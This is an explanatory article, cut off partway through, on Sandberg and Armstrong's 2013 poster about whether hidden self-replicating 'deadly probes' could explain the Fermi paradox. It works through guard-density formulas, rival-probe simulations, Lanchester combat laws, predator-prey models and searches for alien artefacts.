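# "Hunters in the Dark": could hidden killer probes explain the silent sky?

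## The poster and the question it asks

*Hunters in the dark* (2013) is a one-page conference poster by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It examines what they call the deadly probes scenario, a possible explanation for the apparent absence of aliens in which self-replicating machines move through space and destroy young civilizations before those civilizations can spread. Sandberg and Armstrong used game theory to ask whether such machines could keep control of a galaxy while staying hidden from us, and they concluded that the machines are probably not the main reason we see no sign of aliens.

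They presented the poster at the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting in St Andrews in July 2013. The institute's record of the poster links to a folder of the UK SETI Research Network, a group of academics interested in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The network held a session at the meeting on 5 July. The society's press release for that session, *UK launches Search for ExtraTerrestrial Intelligence Research Network* (2013), covers Sandberg's work on travel between galaxies but not the poster. Sandberg and Armstrong do not seem to have followed the one-page poster with a journal article or an arXiv preprint.

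### The silent sky

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilizations could have arisen and the lack of any sign of them. In *The Great Silence* (1983), David Brin gave the name "great silence" to the observation itself, that nobody has seen alien signals, visitors or large works. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" in 1950, but the argument named after him came later. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Michael Hart seems to have been the first to publish it, in 1975. He argued that intelligent beings elsewhere in the galaxy would have reached us by now, and since they are not here, they do not exist.

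The argument depends more on time than on the number of stars. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Hart's calculation that ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to about two million years. Other estimates run up to a billion years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so even the slow estimates leave an early civilization plenty of time.

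In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced the settlers in Hart's argument with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. If every probe made two copies of itself, the 39th round of copying would produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars. Tipler concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

Nobody has built such a probe, though Robert Freitas worked out a design in 1980 that would take 500 years to copy itself. Some sceptics expect copying errors to pile up until the whole lineage fails. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. This is right about growth, but it leaves open whether anyone can build probes that do so.

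Sandberg later came to think that the silence needs rather little explanation. He gave an example in *Where are the aliens?*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018). Suppose that a civilization arises at a given star only if nine things happen, and that the probability of each is somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If each probability is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, which gives about 300 civilizations among the galaxy's 300 billion stars. But if every value in the range is equally likely, the expected number of civilizations falls below one in about 16% of cases. An empty galaxy is then no great surprise, and killer probes are needed to explain the silence only if civilizations would otherwise be common.

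### Killer machines and frightened civilizations

The deadly probes scenario assumes that alien probes would be hostile. It is also called the berserker hypothesis, after Fred Saberhagen's Berserker novels, a science fiction series begun in the 1960s about machines that exterminate life. Brin brought the idea into the scientific debate in a 1983 paper that catalogued the factors that could keep civilizations from meeting.

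Brin supposed that perhaps one civilization in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic enough to build killer probes. That would be enough, because the probes multiply without further help from their makers and kill every other civilization shortly after it discovers radio. Brin considered this consistent with all the facts, and it does not require life to be rare or aliens to dislike travel. Most other explanations of the silence fail if even one civilization expands anyway, while this one needs only a single launch of probes, provided that it came early enough.

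The makers need not have meant any harm. Brin, in *Xenology*, imagines a civilization that lets something of the kind loose by accident, and Centauri Dreams describes harmless scouts whose programming picks up errors over the aeons until some of their descendants turn destructive. (These are the same copying errors that sceptics expect to ruin the probes. For the accident to work, the errors must change what a probe does and leave its ability to reproduce intact.)

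Readers today may well expect the title "Hunters in the dark" to refer to the dark forest hypothesis, which is a different idea. That name comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, which appeared in Chinese in 2008 and in English only in 2015, two years after the poster. *The Fermi Paradox*, a page from the University of Edinburgh's Higgs Centre, describes the hypothesis by comparing the universe to a forest at night, where every advanced civilization is a hunter and none dares light a torch.

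In the dark forest hypothesis, living civilizations choose to hide because each fears that another will strike first, and a great many of them could exist. In the deadly probes scenario, machines do the killing, their makers may be long dead, and few civilizations remain. Sandberg and Armstrong do not model a civilization's choice to stay silent, so their result does little to change how plausible the dark forest hypothesis is. They argue against the deadly probes scenario, though a reader who knows only the paper's title could easily think they support it.

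### Probes that cross between galaxies

Sandberg and Armstrong's own work gave them a reason to take killer probes seriously. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), completed that March, they argued that a civilization able to travel between stars could also send probes to other galaxies, using only trivial resources. They assumed only that known physics holds and that, in the long run, humans will be able to copy whatever nature does and machines will be able to do any task that people can.

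In the plan, automated machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work speeds up and finishes in about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach, without hopping from star to star. The part of the probe that does the copying weighs 30 grams. A fusion-powered probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light weighs 15 tonnes in total, almost all of it fuel for braking.

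Launching two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies requires 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm turns a third of that into usable power and the launchers waste half of what they receive, the launches need about 21,600 seconds of the Sun's output, which is the six hours in the title.

Armstrong and Sandberg then ran the calculation backwards to find how many galaxies are close enough for a probe launched from them to have reached us by now.

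| Time of launch | Probes at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 3 billion years ago | 10.7 million | 38 million | 64.6 million |
| 4 billion years ago | 31.4 million | 106 million | 174 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

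Sandberg and Armstrong estimate that this enlarges the volume from which someone could have reached us by eight to nine orders of magnitude. In the table's galaxy counts, the increase exceeds eight orders only for fast probes that left at least four billion years ago, and it never reaches nine. The smaller increases are still enough for the argument, since even the lowest adds hundreds of thousands of galaxies where somebody might have built a probe.

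The authors considered intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a speck of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, and for the farthest galaxies they calculated that it would take about 31 launches to get one probe through. That number grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Slower probes need fewer than two launches per galaxy, and the same change would raise this to at most a thousand. The right-hand column of the table is therefore much less certain than the other two.

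A civilization would also need a motive. Armstrong and Sandberg offer one that comes close to the deadly probes scenario. A civilization might have no use for the rest of the universe but still not want to risk somebody else taking it. It would expect others to reason the same way, and moving first takes very few resources. So it sends out "police probes" that sit quietly everywhere and prevent unauthorized changes. These probes could enforce the arrangement described by the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens are present but leave us alone. With harsher instructions, they would be deadly probes.

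The two works of 2013 seem to disagree about what the intergalactic model implies for deadly probes. On the poster, Sandberg and Armstrong call the model "very compatible" with such probes. In *Eternity in six hours* they write that it makes them less probable. If probes take few enough resources to put everywhere, they would miss very few civilizations, and those few would probably live at remote times or in peculiar places. Humans are still here, and Earth does not appear to be peculiar. The poster and the paper can both be right, because easy travel between galaxies would let one maker plant killers in every galaxy but would also make it strange that they missed us.

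### Kipping's model

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), by Columbia University astronomer David Kipping, is the most recent treatment of intergalactic spread. Armstrong and Sandberg had worked out what the journey would require. Kipping asks how rare launches must be for much of the universe to remain untouched. He models "infections", meaning any self-spreading change that stops a region from producing observers like us. Deadly probes would qualify, and so would machines that turned inhabited planets into computers without noticing the inhabitants.

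Kipping's model has three parameters. Each galaxy produces an infection of its own at some constant rate, the spawn rate λ. An infection then expands in all directions at speed u. And no infection starts before a chosen date. Let X be the number of infections, home-grown or from outside, that one would expect to have hit a typical galaxy by now. The chance that it has escaped them all is e^(−X), so the infected fraction of galaxies is

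f = 1 − e^(−X).

X is proportional to λ. The part of X that comes from outside is also proportional to the cube of u, because a front that moves twice as fast sweeps out eight times the volume. Kipping accounts for the expansion of the universe, which limits the fronts' spread.

If fronts move at a tenth of the speed of light and launches begin no earlier than 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in 240,000 has to have produced an infection for infections to reach half of all galaxies by today. That start date is deliberately late. It allows the oldest known rocky planets as much time as Earth needed to produce a technological species. If launches could begin at 4.5 billion years, one galaxy in a million would be enough. For fronts close to the speed of light, one in a billion is enough.

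A tenfold rise in the spawn rate is also enough to take the universe from half filled, where X is about 0.69, to 99.9% filled, where X is about 6.9. Since nobody knows the spawn rate to within many factors of ten, it would be something of a coincidence if the universe fell between the two.

Kipping points out that our existence is only weak evidence that nobody, or hardly anybody, has ever launched such a probe. Observers can only find themselves in regions that the infection has not reached, however few those are. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only surviving observers can collect evidence. Some philosophers also think we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, a rule known as the self-indication assumption. Under that rule, and if observers arise in proportion to λ, the number of surviving observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where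 k is a constant. This number is largest when the infected fraction is about 63%. Kipping treats the figure as a heuristic, and philosophers disagree about the rule.

In Kipping's model, the fronts never fight one another, and no civilization resists or detects them. The model can therefore show how easily killers could spread, but not whether they could hold the territory they took or whether we would have noticed them. Sandberg and Armstrong had examined both questions thirteen years earlier.

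### Four conditions

For deadly probes to explain what we see, the poster requires four things of them:

- They must cause the silence. Some other obstacle may remove a few civilizations, but the probes have to account for most of the missing ones.
- They must be compatible with our existence. Humans have used radio for more than a century, and on Brin's version of the story that should already have been fatal.
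- They must stay unseen. Astronomers have found no probes, no wars between probes and no wreckage.
- A newcomer, meaning a young civilization that tries to build and launch probes of its own, must find it impossible to overthrow them. One successful revolt would be enough to fill the sky with somebody visible.

Each of these is easy to meet alone, but they tend to conflict. Probes thorough enough to silence a galaxy should have silenced Earth too, and a force strong enough to crush every newcomer may be too large to hide. Could such probes keep control indefinitely, against both newcomers and other probes? If so, would observers in our position still be alive and looking at an empty sky?

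## One kind of probe in control: how many are needed to stop a newcomer

In the simplest case on the poster, a single maker's probes got everywhere first. Sandberg and Armstrong call this Type 1 stability, in which one dominant probe species can stop any newcomer from launching probes. A probe species is all the probes that descend from one maker and do not attack each other. A large force would be hard to hide, so the case depends on how few probes are enough to stop a newcomer.

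### The threshold

Call the dominant species' probes guards, to keep them apart from the newcomer's. Suppose that they lie at random through space, with an average of ρ guards per unit of volume. A sphere of radius r then contains 4πr³ρ/3 guards on average. To get the chance that it contains none, cut the sphere into a great many tiny cells, each with a very small and independent chance of holding a guard. Multiplying together the chances that each cell is empty gives

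P(no guard) = exp(−4πr³ρ/3).

With an average of one guard per sphere, 37% of spheres are empty. With an average of five, fewer than 1% are.

A newcomer that wants to send out N probes exposes itself when it builds them, when it launches them and when they brake at their destinations. Each activity has a detection radius, the distance within which a guard will notice it. Call these r₁, r₂ and r₃. The calculation assumes that one guard in range is enough, so a probe gets through only if all three spheres are empty. If the three chances are independent, they multiply, and the expected number of survivors is

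N × exp(−4πρ(r₁³ + r₂³ + r₃³)/3).

Sandberg and Armstrong put the threshold at the density where this number is one. Taking logarithms gives

ρ = (3/4π) × ln N / (r₁³ + r₂³ + r₃³).

They set N at 4 billion, roughly the number of galaxies the fastest probes can reach in their intergalactic model. The natural logarithm of 4 billion is 22.1. If the three radii are equal, the threshold is a third of that, or about 7.4 guards per detection sphere.

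For a radius of 50 AU, which takes in all the planets, this comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ guards per cubic AU. An AU, or astronomical unit, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The poster has "per AU", which must be a slip. For a radius of one parsec, or 3.26 light years, the density is 1.8 guards per cubic parsec.

The guards' range matters far more than anything the newcomer does. A newcomer that launches a thousand times as many probes raises the requirement only from 7.4 guards per sphere to 9.7, but extending the guards' range from 50 AU to a parsec cuts the required density by a factor of 70 billion. With a 50 AU range, about 120 billion guards per cubic parsec would be needed to cover all of space. They hardly need to cover it all, since newcomers build and brake near stars, where the raw material is. Seven or eight guards at each of the galaxy's 300 billion stars comes to about 2.2 trillion.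 In Tipler's doubling scheme, producing that many takes only three more rounds of copying than producing one probe per star.

One expected survivor is too many for the guards, however. If each probe survives independently, a newcomer at the threshold has a 63% chance of getting at least one probe through, and one is enough to start a new lineage. Bringing the expected number down to a hundredth takes 8.9 guards per sphere. Like most corrections to the formula, this one requires few extra guards, because the chance of escape falls exponentially as guards are added.

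### If one guard is not enough

A single guard may be unable to stop a civilization that is launching 4 billion probes. In their poster, Sandberg and Armstrong also consider the case where stopping a launch takes N inhibitors, or guards. They state that the required density then scales as √N, which gives about 63,000 guards per solar system for N = 4 billion. They don't derive the square root. If each guard could stop only one probe, it would take 4 billion guards. The figure of 63,000 would be right if each guard could stop about 63,000 probes, but they give no reason to think so.

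The difference between seven guards and 63,000 may matter less than it seems, because guards can copy themselves. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, works out how a self-replicating factory might grow on the Moon. It starts as a single ten-tonne module, and each module makes two more every six months. The number of modules passes 63,000 after 5.5 years and reaches about 1.5 million after 6.5 years, or 13 generations. In *Eternity in six hours*, the newcomer needs about 31 years to take Mercury apart, so a few guards that noticed the work early would have time to build a large force, which would be visible but would no longer need to hide.

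### Where the formula fails

The formula multiplies the chances of escaping notice during building and during launching, as if the newcomer met a new set of guards each time. Sandberg and Armstrong do not discuss what happens if the guards are the same. Suppose the newcomer builds and launches in the same place and the guards stay where they are. If no guard was near enough to notice the building, none is near enough to notice the launch either. All N probes then escape notice together at both stages, and only the braking happens in a different place for each probe.

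With n guards per sphere on average, the newcomer's home is then unguarded with probability e⁻ⁿ, and in that case N × e⁻ⁿ probes get through. At the poster's threshold of 7.4, about one newcomer in 1,600 has no guard at home, and about 2.5 million of its 4 billion probes brake unnoticed. Averaged over all newcomers, about 1,600 probes survive per newcomer instead of one. To bring the average back to one, n has to rise to ln N / 2, or about 11.

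Even at 11 guards per sphere, the average is misleading, because about one newcomer in 63,000 gets 63,000 probes away and the rest get none. The important risk is that any newcomer at all finds its home unguarded, and this becomes more likely as more newcomers arise. If a million arise, about 16 escape. Keeping the chance of even one escape below 1% takes a little over 18 guards per sphere. The risk is therefore much greater than the formula suggests, but the guards can remove it with two or three times as many probes.

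Light takes almost seven hours to cross 50 AU, and the launch in *Eternity in six hours* takes six, so a guard near the edge of the detection sphere would also learn of the launch only after it was over. Stopping such a newcomer therefore depends almost entirely on noticing the construction before the launch, which is another reason to prefer 11 over 7.4.

Other assumptions make the formula overestimate how many guards are needed. It scatters them at random, which leaves gaps however many there are. On a regular cubic grid, 2.7 guards per sphere would cover every point. Guards that orbit a star cannot hold a grid, but their movement helps to close the gaps. At 50 AU from the Sun a guard moves nearly one AU a year, so a gap may close before a 31-year project is finished. A maker could also assign several guards to every star. With a 50 AU range, one working guard would then watch over a system's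 planets, and the others would be backups.

Guards break down, and replacing them means making copies, which again risks copying errors. Wiley (2011) argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that the danger is small. Filling the galaxy with probes takes about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, yet many people never develop a malignant cancer.

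This holds for the spread of the probes but not for the long occupation that follows. If each of the 2.2 trillion guards lasts a million years, keeping them at full strength for five billion years takes about 10,000 trillion copies, which eliminates Wiley's margin. Good engineering might restore it. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, but the cap would have to allow 5,000 generations of guards, which makes it a weak safeguard. Even rare errors could matter, because a strain of guards that began to attack the others would end one-species control.

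### Could a handful of guards hide here?

Wiley estimates that the solar system should now contain between 100 and 100 billion self-replicating probes, and calls the result absurd. The estimate multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed, counting each colony separately (100,000 to 10 billion), by the share that send probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each one starts (one to ten) and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). In this calculation, no society stops another. Under Type 1 stability, one species stops all the others, and it can leave as few probes in each system as it needs to do so. The absence of the many probes Wiley predicts is therefore not evidence against the presence of seven guard probes.

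Those seven would be very hard to find. If they were scattered at random within 50 AU, the nearest would typically be about 23 AU from us, between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. At that distance, a dark object ten metres across is more than ten thousand times too faint for any existing telescope to detect.

In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) tried to measure how strongly the lack of discoveries supports the absence of probes. They considered probes of one to ten metres that are not deliberately hidden. Let f be the share of a region that people have searched finely enough to see such a probe. If the region contains a probe, the chance of missing it is 1 − f. If we start with even odds that the region is empty and the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1/(2 − f) that it is empty.

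| Region | Share searched | Probability that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | 0.77 to 1 |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | at most 0.67 |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | at most 0.53 |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.001 | 0.50 |

We have learned practically nothing about the two belts from the searches. Seven guards are only slightly easier to find than one, since a search that covers a thousandth of the space they might occupy will miss all seven 99% of the time. Much of this coverage is also less thorough than it sounds. Ellery considers the Moon well enough mapped to exclude artefacts on its surface, though not buried ones. But *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review that Ellery co-wrote, points out that nobody has yet systematically searched the half-metre images of the Moon. The review is the safer guide, because a map rules out only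 what somebody has looked for in it. Even a systematic search could miss a probe, because a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder look much alike in such images, as Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note. Further out, the best maps of Neptune's moons show nothing smaller than about three kilometres and cover only a third of the surface.

Astronomers have rarely searched nearby space for probes. They looked near the Earth with optical telescopes in the early 1980s and found none. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, tried a new method, looking for flashes inside the Earth's shadow, where sunlight cannot glint off satellites and debris. They found some uncatalogued events that need following up, but the method detects only objects that give off their own light, so it would miss a dark or dormant guard.

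Villarroel's group had earlier found nine points of light on a photographic plate from 1950, seven years before the first satellite. The points were missing from another plate taken half an hour before. According to Vidal and colleagues, one later analysis attributed them to flaws in the emulsion, and a study from 2026 disputes much of the statistical case for objects in orbit. The points are weak evidence for probes of any kind.

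Probes might also leave traces of their work. Ellery expects them to mine asteroids but doubts that we could detect it. A self-copying machine wastes little, and the clays left over from processing asteroid rock resemble those that form there naturally. Mining helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere to fuel a starship would change the atmosphere's composition by about one part in a trillion.

The Moon is more promising, since its gravity and minerals make it the better site for a factory. Ellery suggests that the factory would run on thorium reactors, which would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium-144 or barium-137. A similar anomaly in uranium led scientists to discover the natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon, which ran about 1.8 billion years ago. Finding such an anomaly on the Moon would take very sensitive measurements at the site.

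Ellery gives one argument against there being guards still working in the solar system. They would need repairs every few centuries with material from the Moon, and launching that material would take installations that we do not see there. But Ellery also says that rebuilding the factories in 6.5 years whenever they are needed may take fewer resources than maintaining them for 300 years. A guard could also get its material elsewhere, or spend most of its time switched off except for the part that keeps watch. Vidal and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that equipment wears ten times faster in use than when dormant.

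Deliberate hiding makes all of this harder. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, assumes that an advanced enough civilization could hide its artefacts from us, but thinks it could not hide its dust. Any spacefaring industry would shed specks of unusual alloys a thousandth of a millimetre across. Starlight would push some of them into interstellar space, and a few may have ended up in lunar soil. Looking for them there is a better test for a galaxy with many hidden civilizations than for one under Type 1 stability, where only the probes' maker may have built a large industry, perhaps billions of years ago and far away.

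### Guards at long range

Guards with a range of one parsec would escape any search of the solar system. At a density of 1.8 per cubic parsec, the nearest would typically be about 1.5 light years away, and the chance that one lies within 50 AU of the Sun is about one in ten billion.

Whether the probes in control could notice a newcomer from so far away depends on how its ships work. Ellery cites estimates that a telescope could detect the radio emission of a ship braking with a magnetic sail from about 1,000 light years away, and the light of an antimatter drive from about 100. The X-rays from a fusion engine, which *Eternity in six hours* relies on for its slower probes, would be detectable from only about one light year away.

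Stopping a newcomer in time is harder than noticing it. Light from a building project takes 3.3 years to travel one parsec, and a guard moving at half the speed of light needs another 6.5 years to get there. The guard arrives about ten years after the work begins, which is soon enough to interrupt a 31-year project but far too late to interrupt a six-hour launch. It may also be too late if the guard is responding to a probe's braking, since by then a probe that copied itself at Ellery's rate could have built more than a million factories. Even a weapon that travelled at the speed of light would strike 6.5 years after the probe had braked. The formula leaves out this delay between noticing a newcomer and stopping it, which can be years at a distance of one parsec.

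Short-range guards avoid this delay, but they have to sit in the systems where newcomers will eventually look for them. They need little more than dark surfaces and distant orbits to stay hidden from us. But a newcomer with much better instruments might search its own system thoroughly before it built anything large, and could then attack the guards or work around them. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that under Type 1 stability the probes must be very stealthy or act at long range.

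## Rival kinds of probe: why they would not stay hidden

A single probe species loses its monopoly if a second maker's probes establish themselves, or if some of its own guards turn against the rest. The poster's next case is Type 2 stability, in which two or more probe species coexist and none can win. To see whether rivals could coexist and stay hidden, Sandberg and Armstrong built an agent-based model, a simulation in which each probe follows a few simple rules.

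### The rules of the simulation

Two species with equal technology share a volume of space. A probe is invisible while it is dormant or coasting with its engine off. When it attacks, accelerates or reproduces, every enemy within a fixed radius can see it and attack it. But they have to reach it first, and attacking makes them visible too, so the target's friends may intercept them.

The simplest case leaves out the friends and assumes that any enemy within the radius will destroy the visible probe. The probe then survives only if no enemies are within that radius, which has a probability of exp(−4πr³ρ/3), the same expression as in the one-species case. The results below assume an average of one enemy per unit of volume.

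| Detection radius | Average number of enemies in range | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 59% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.5% |

The target's friends complicate this, because every attack exposes the attacker to them. If both species are equally dense, an attacker has as many enemies in range, on average, as its target had. If a visible probe draws fewer than one attacker on average, a fight should die out after a few exchanges. If it draws several, one act of reproduction could start a battle spreading far beyond the original sphere. At a density of one, the average number of attackers passes one at a radius of 0.62.

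This fits what Sandberg and Armstrong found. A visible probe could escape when enemies were thinly spread. At high density, the two sides wore each other down, and their losses followed Lanchester's linear law.

### Two laws of attrition

The engineer Frederick Lanchester devised two simple models of combat during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives both. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units, and let r and g be their effectiveness. If every unit can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

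dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant. This is the square law. If the units fire blindly into an area, each side's losses also depend on how many targets it has there:

dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG.

Now rR − gG stays constant, which is the linear law. If 100 units fight 80 equally good ones until the 80 are gone, √(100² − 80²) = 60 of the larger force survive under the square law and 20 under the linear law.

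Hidden probes should follow the linear law because they cannot all fire at once. A probe can attack only an enemy that reveals itself nearby, and the number of such meetings depends on how many probes both sides have.

The linear law helps a species that wants to hide. Under the square law, as MacKay shows, an army that splits into N equal groups and lets the enemy meet them one at a time has only 1/N of the fighting strength it would have had together. Under the linear law, splitting does not reduce an army's strength, so a species can safely scatter its probes. The larger force in the example also loses 80% of its units under the linear law, compared with 40% under the square law, which makes a war between near equals less attractive.

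The losing side also lasts longer under the linear law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the exact course of such a battle. In the example, reducing the weaker side from 80 units to one takes about 15 times as long as killing the first 40, compared with 2.3 times as long under the square law. Since one surviving probe can restart its lineage, a species that has clearly won may still be unable to wipe out its rival.

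### From empty borders to an arms race

Once the simulated probes could reproduce, the two species separated into regions with empty borders. A probe that copies itself near the enemy reveals its position, while one deep inside its own region is out of enemy range, so probes multiply in the interior and disappear from the border.

Sandberg and Armstrong infer that both sides will keep building probes until they have used all the available resources, and that we would see the result. If Sandberg and Armstrong are right, rival species cannot explain the silence.

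There is certainly no sign of such a race here. The solar system still has its asteroid belt, its moons and its planets. Further away, a star whose surroundings had become machinery would glow in the infrared. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* reports that searches of data from two infrared satellites found no such stars, and that nobody has seen a whole galaxy with this glow either. (Dust around young stars and red giants looks similar, so the stellar searches could have missed some.)

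The inference from empty borders to total war is less secure. The poster's subtitle includes the phrase "game theory analysis", but Sandberg and Armstrong use the term loosely. They don't specify payoffs (how much each side values victory, peace or survival) or compute an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no side would gain by changing only its own).

Their inference would follow if the two species were in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each can build or hold back, and each prefers victory to peace, peace to stalemate, and stalemate to defeat. Each then does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up in a stalemate, though both would have preferred peace. But a maker that only wanted to keep the galaxy undeveloped might prefer peace with a like-minded rival to a victory that used up the galaxy. Two such makers could both hold back, as long as each trusted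 the other to do so.

Trust would be difficult, since neither side could inspect the other's interior. With the simulation's fixed range of 50 AU, a species could never tell what its rival was doing around the next star, and might build out of fear. In reality, larger projects are visible from further away, so a species that turned whole planetary systems into factories would show every hidden enemy where to strike. This gives each side a reason to stop well before it has used everything, though a large enough force might not mind being seen.

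In the simulation, small regions also slowly disappear as large ones grow. If this continued, one species would eventually own everything. It could then stop building and go quiet, turning Type 2 stability into Type 1. Ellery expects much the same sequence, in which rivals explore quietly until they have to compete for resources, and the conflict leaves one winner.

Nobody knows how long this would take in a galaxy. In one-dimensional models of competing species, the regions grow in proportion to time, but with more than five species they can stop growing. Stars in the inner Milky Way also complete their orbits in less time than those farther out, which would stretch the regions and bring rivals into contact again. It is therefore possible that one kind of probe has won here and is now quiet, but then we might expect to see fighting in other galaxies. We see distant galaxies as they were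 at many different times in the past, so if rival probes were common, some of those galaxies should appear in the middle of the fighting.

### Sandberg's restatement

In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg argued that hidden killer probes would have to treat any new strain of probe as another opponent. He said that attempts to model such an ecosystem do not lead to a stable equilibrium. More and more resources go into machines that fight other machines, until there is "gigantic space warfare everywhere".

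Wiblin suggested that this would happen only if many civilizations launched killer probes. Sandberg replied that even if there are few civilizations, the probes must be able to defeat any newcomer that launches its own replicators. This requirement is reasonable, but it does not by itself lead to a galaxy-wide war, because the arms race requires a rival that has already spread. A newcomer starts with one planet, and an established species that notices it early need not fight it as an equal.

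Sandberg also gave a reason to expect such rivals. The best defence against self-replicating killers is a widely dispersed force that can repair itself, and such a force would also consist of self-replicating killing machines. He thought these defenders might be the alien artefacts we are most likely to find.

So a civilization could launch armed probes without being hostile. Brin estimates that one in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic enough to do so, but the share that would arm themselves could be far higher. A rival would also find it hard to tell a defensive build-up from preparation for an attack, so two species that wanted only safety could still end up in an arms race.

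### Rivals that arise by copying errors

Rivals can also arise inside one species. If copying errors cause some probes to treat others as raw material, the population splits into predators and prey. Several authors have suggested that the predators might remove enough probes to explain why we see none.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea on a network of 500 stars. At each star the populations follow a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of foxes and rabbits. With x for prey and y for predators, they are

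dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy,

with extra terms for probes that travel between neighbouring stars. Prey multiply at rate α until they approach K, the largest number that a star can support. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, and they die at rate γ.

In Forgan's basic case, the capacity K is 20,000 probes per star. Ignoring the small flow between stars, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The predators remove 95% of the prey, but half a million remain across the network. When Forgan varied the growth rates, the capacity and the traffic between stars, the numbers often oscillated, but large populations of prey persisted. Forgan concluded that predation is "weak at best" as an answer to the Fermi paradox.

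Forgan's model is convincing evidence that predators would not clear the galaxy of probes, but weaker evidence that we would see the probes. The model has no rule for visibility, and a thousand ten-metre objects scattered through the solar system would be hard to find.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that Forgan's predators behave too much like foxes. A fox starves without rabbits, but a mutant probe can still mine an asteroid. They therefore give the predators a resource supply of their own, at rate A, and let prey turn into predators at a small rate B:

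dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx.

If A is greater than γ, predators increase even when there are no prey. Once their number passes (α − B)/β, the prey decline and never recover, because the predators keep increasing. The mutants replace their ancestors and spread about as fast as the ancestors would have. A single mutation is enough, since the result holds with B set to zero after the first predators appear.

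Copying errors thus make killer probes a worse explanation of the silence. Each new strain can replace the last, so one species may remain in control, but it is no longer the one the maker designed and may not have kept the instruction to hide. The model leaves out much of what shapes the outcome on the poster, including space, detection and prey that fight back effectively. Chen and colleagues mention probes from rival civilizations only as an open case, saying that they might consume or evade one another, or even cooperate.

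In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg answers that good engineering can prevent mutation. Error-correcting codes add redundant information, so a machine can detect and repair a damaged copy of its program. He thinks a well-designed probe could make it practically certain that its programming would never change in the history of the universe. Chen and colleagues instead assume that errors are unavoidable.

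The arithmetic supports Sandberg, at least for random errors. Keeping 2.2 trillion guards at full strength for five billion years took about 10,000 trillion copies. Suppose every copy starts with an error and must pass three independent checks, each of which misses one error in a million. The chance that even one faulty copy gets through is then about 1%. Making the checks independent is difficult, though, because one flaw in the design could disable all three. Error correction also makes only a revolt by mutants less likely, and the rivals in the simulation could just as well come from two different civilizations.

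### Whether to attack when others may be watching

The simulated probes fight by fixed rules, so the simulation cannot show whether attacking is wise when it may reveal the attacker to others. Dam (2026) studies this choice in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. An agent that has located another nearby can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be sure that it knows everyone close enough to respond.

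Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike, though not the poster, and found that ten of them assume a known set of players. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), for example, apply a two-player Cold War game to first contact. War is the risk-dominant outcome in their game, which roughly means attacking is the better bet for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Kuusela and Roy (2024) find that a strong civilization may attack a growing one if it expects to be overtaken and is unsure of the other's intentions. Ellery, whom Dam does not discuss, similarly argues that a prisoner's dilemma played only once leads each side to destroy the other.

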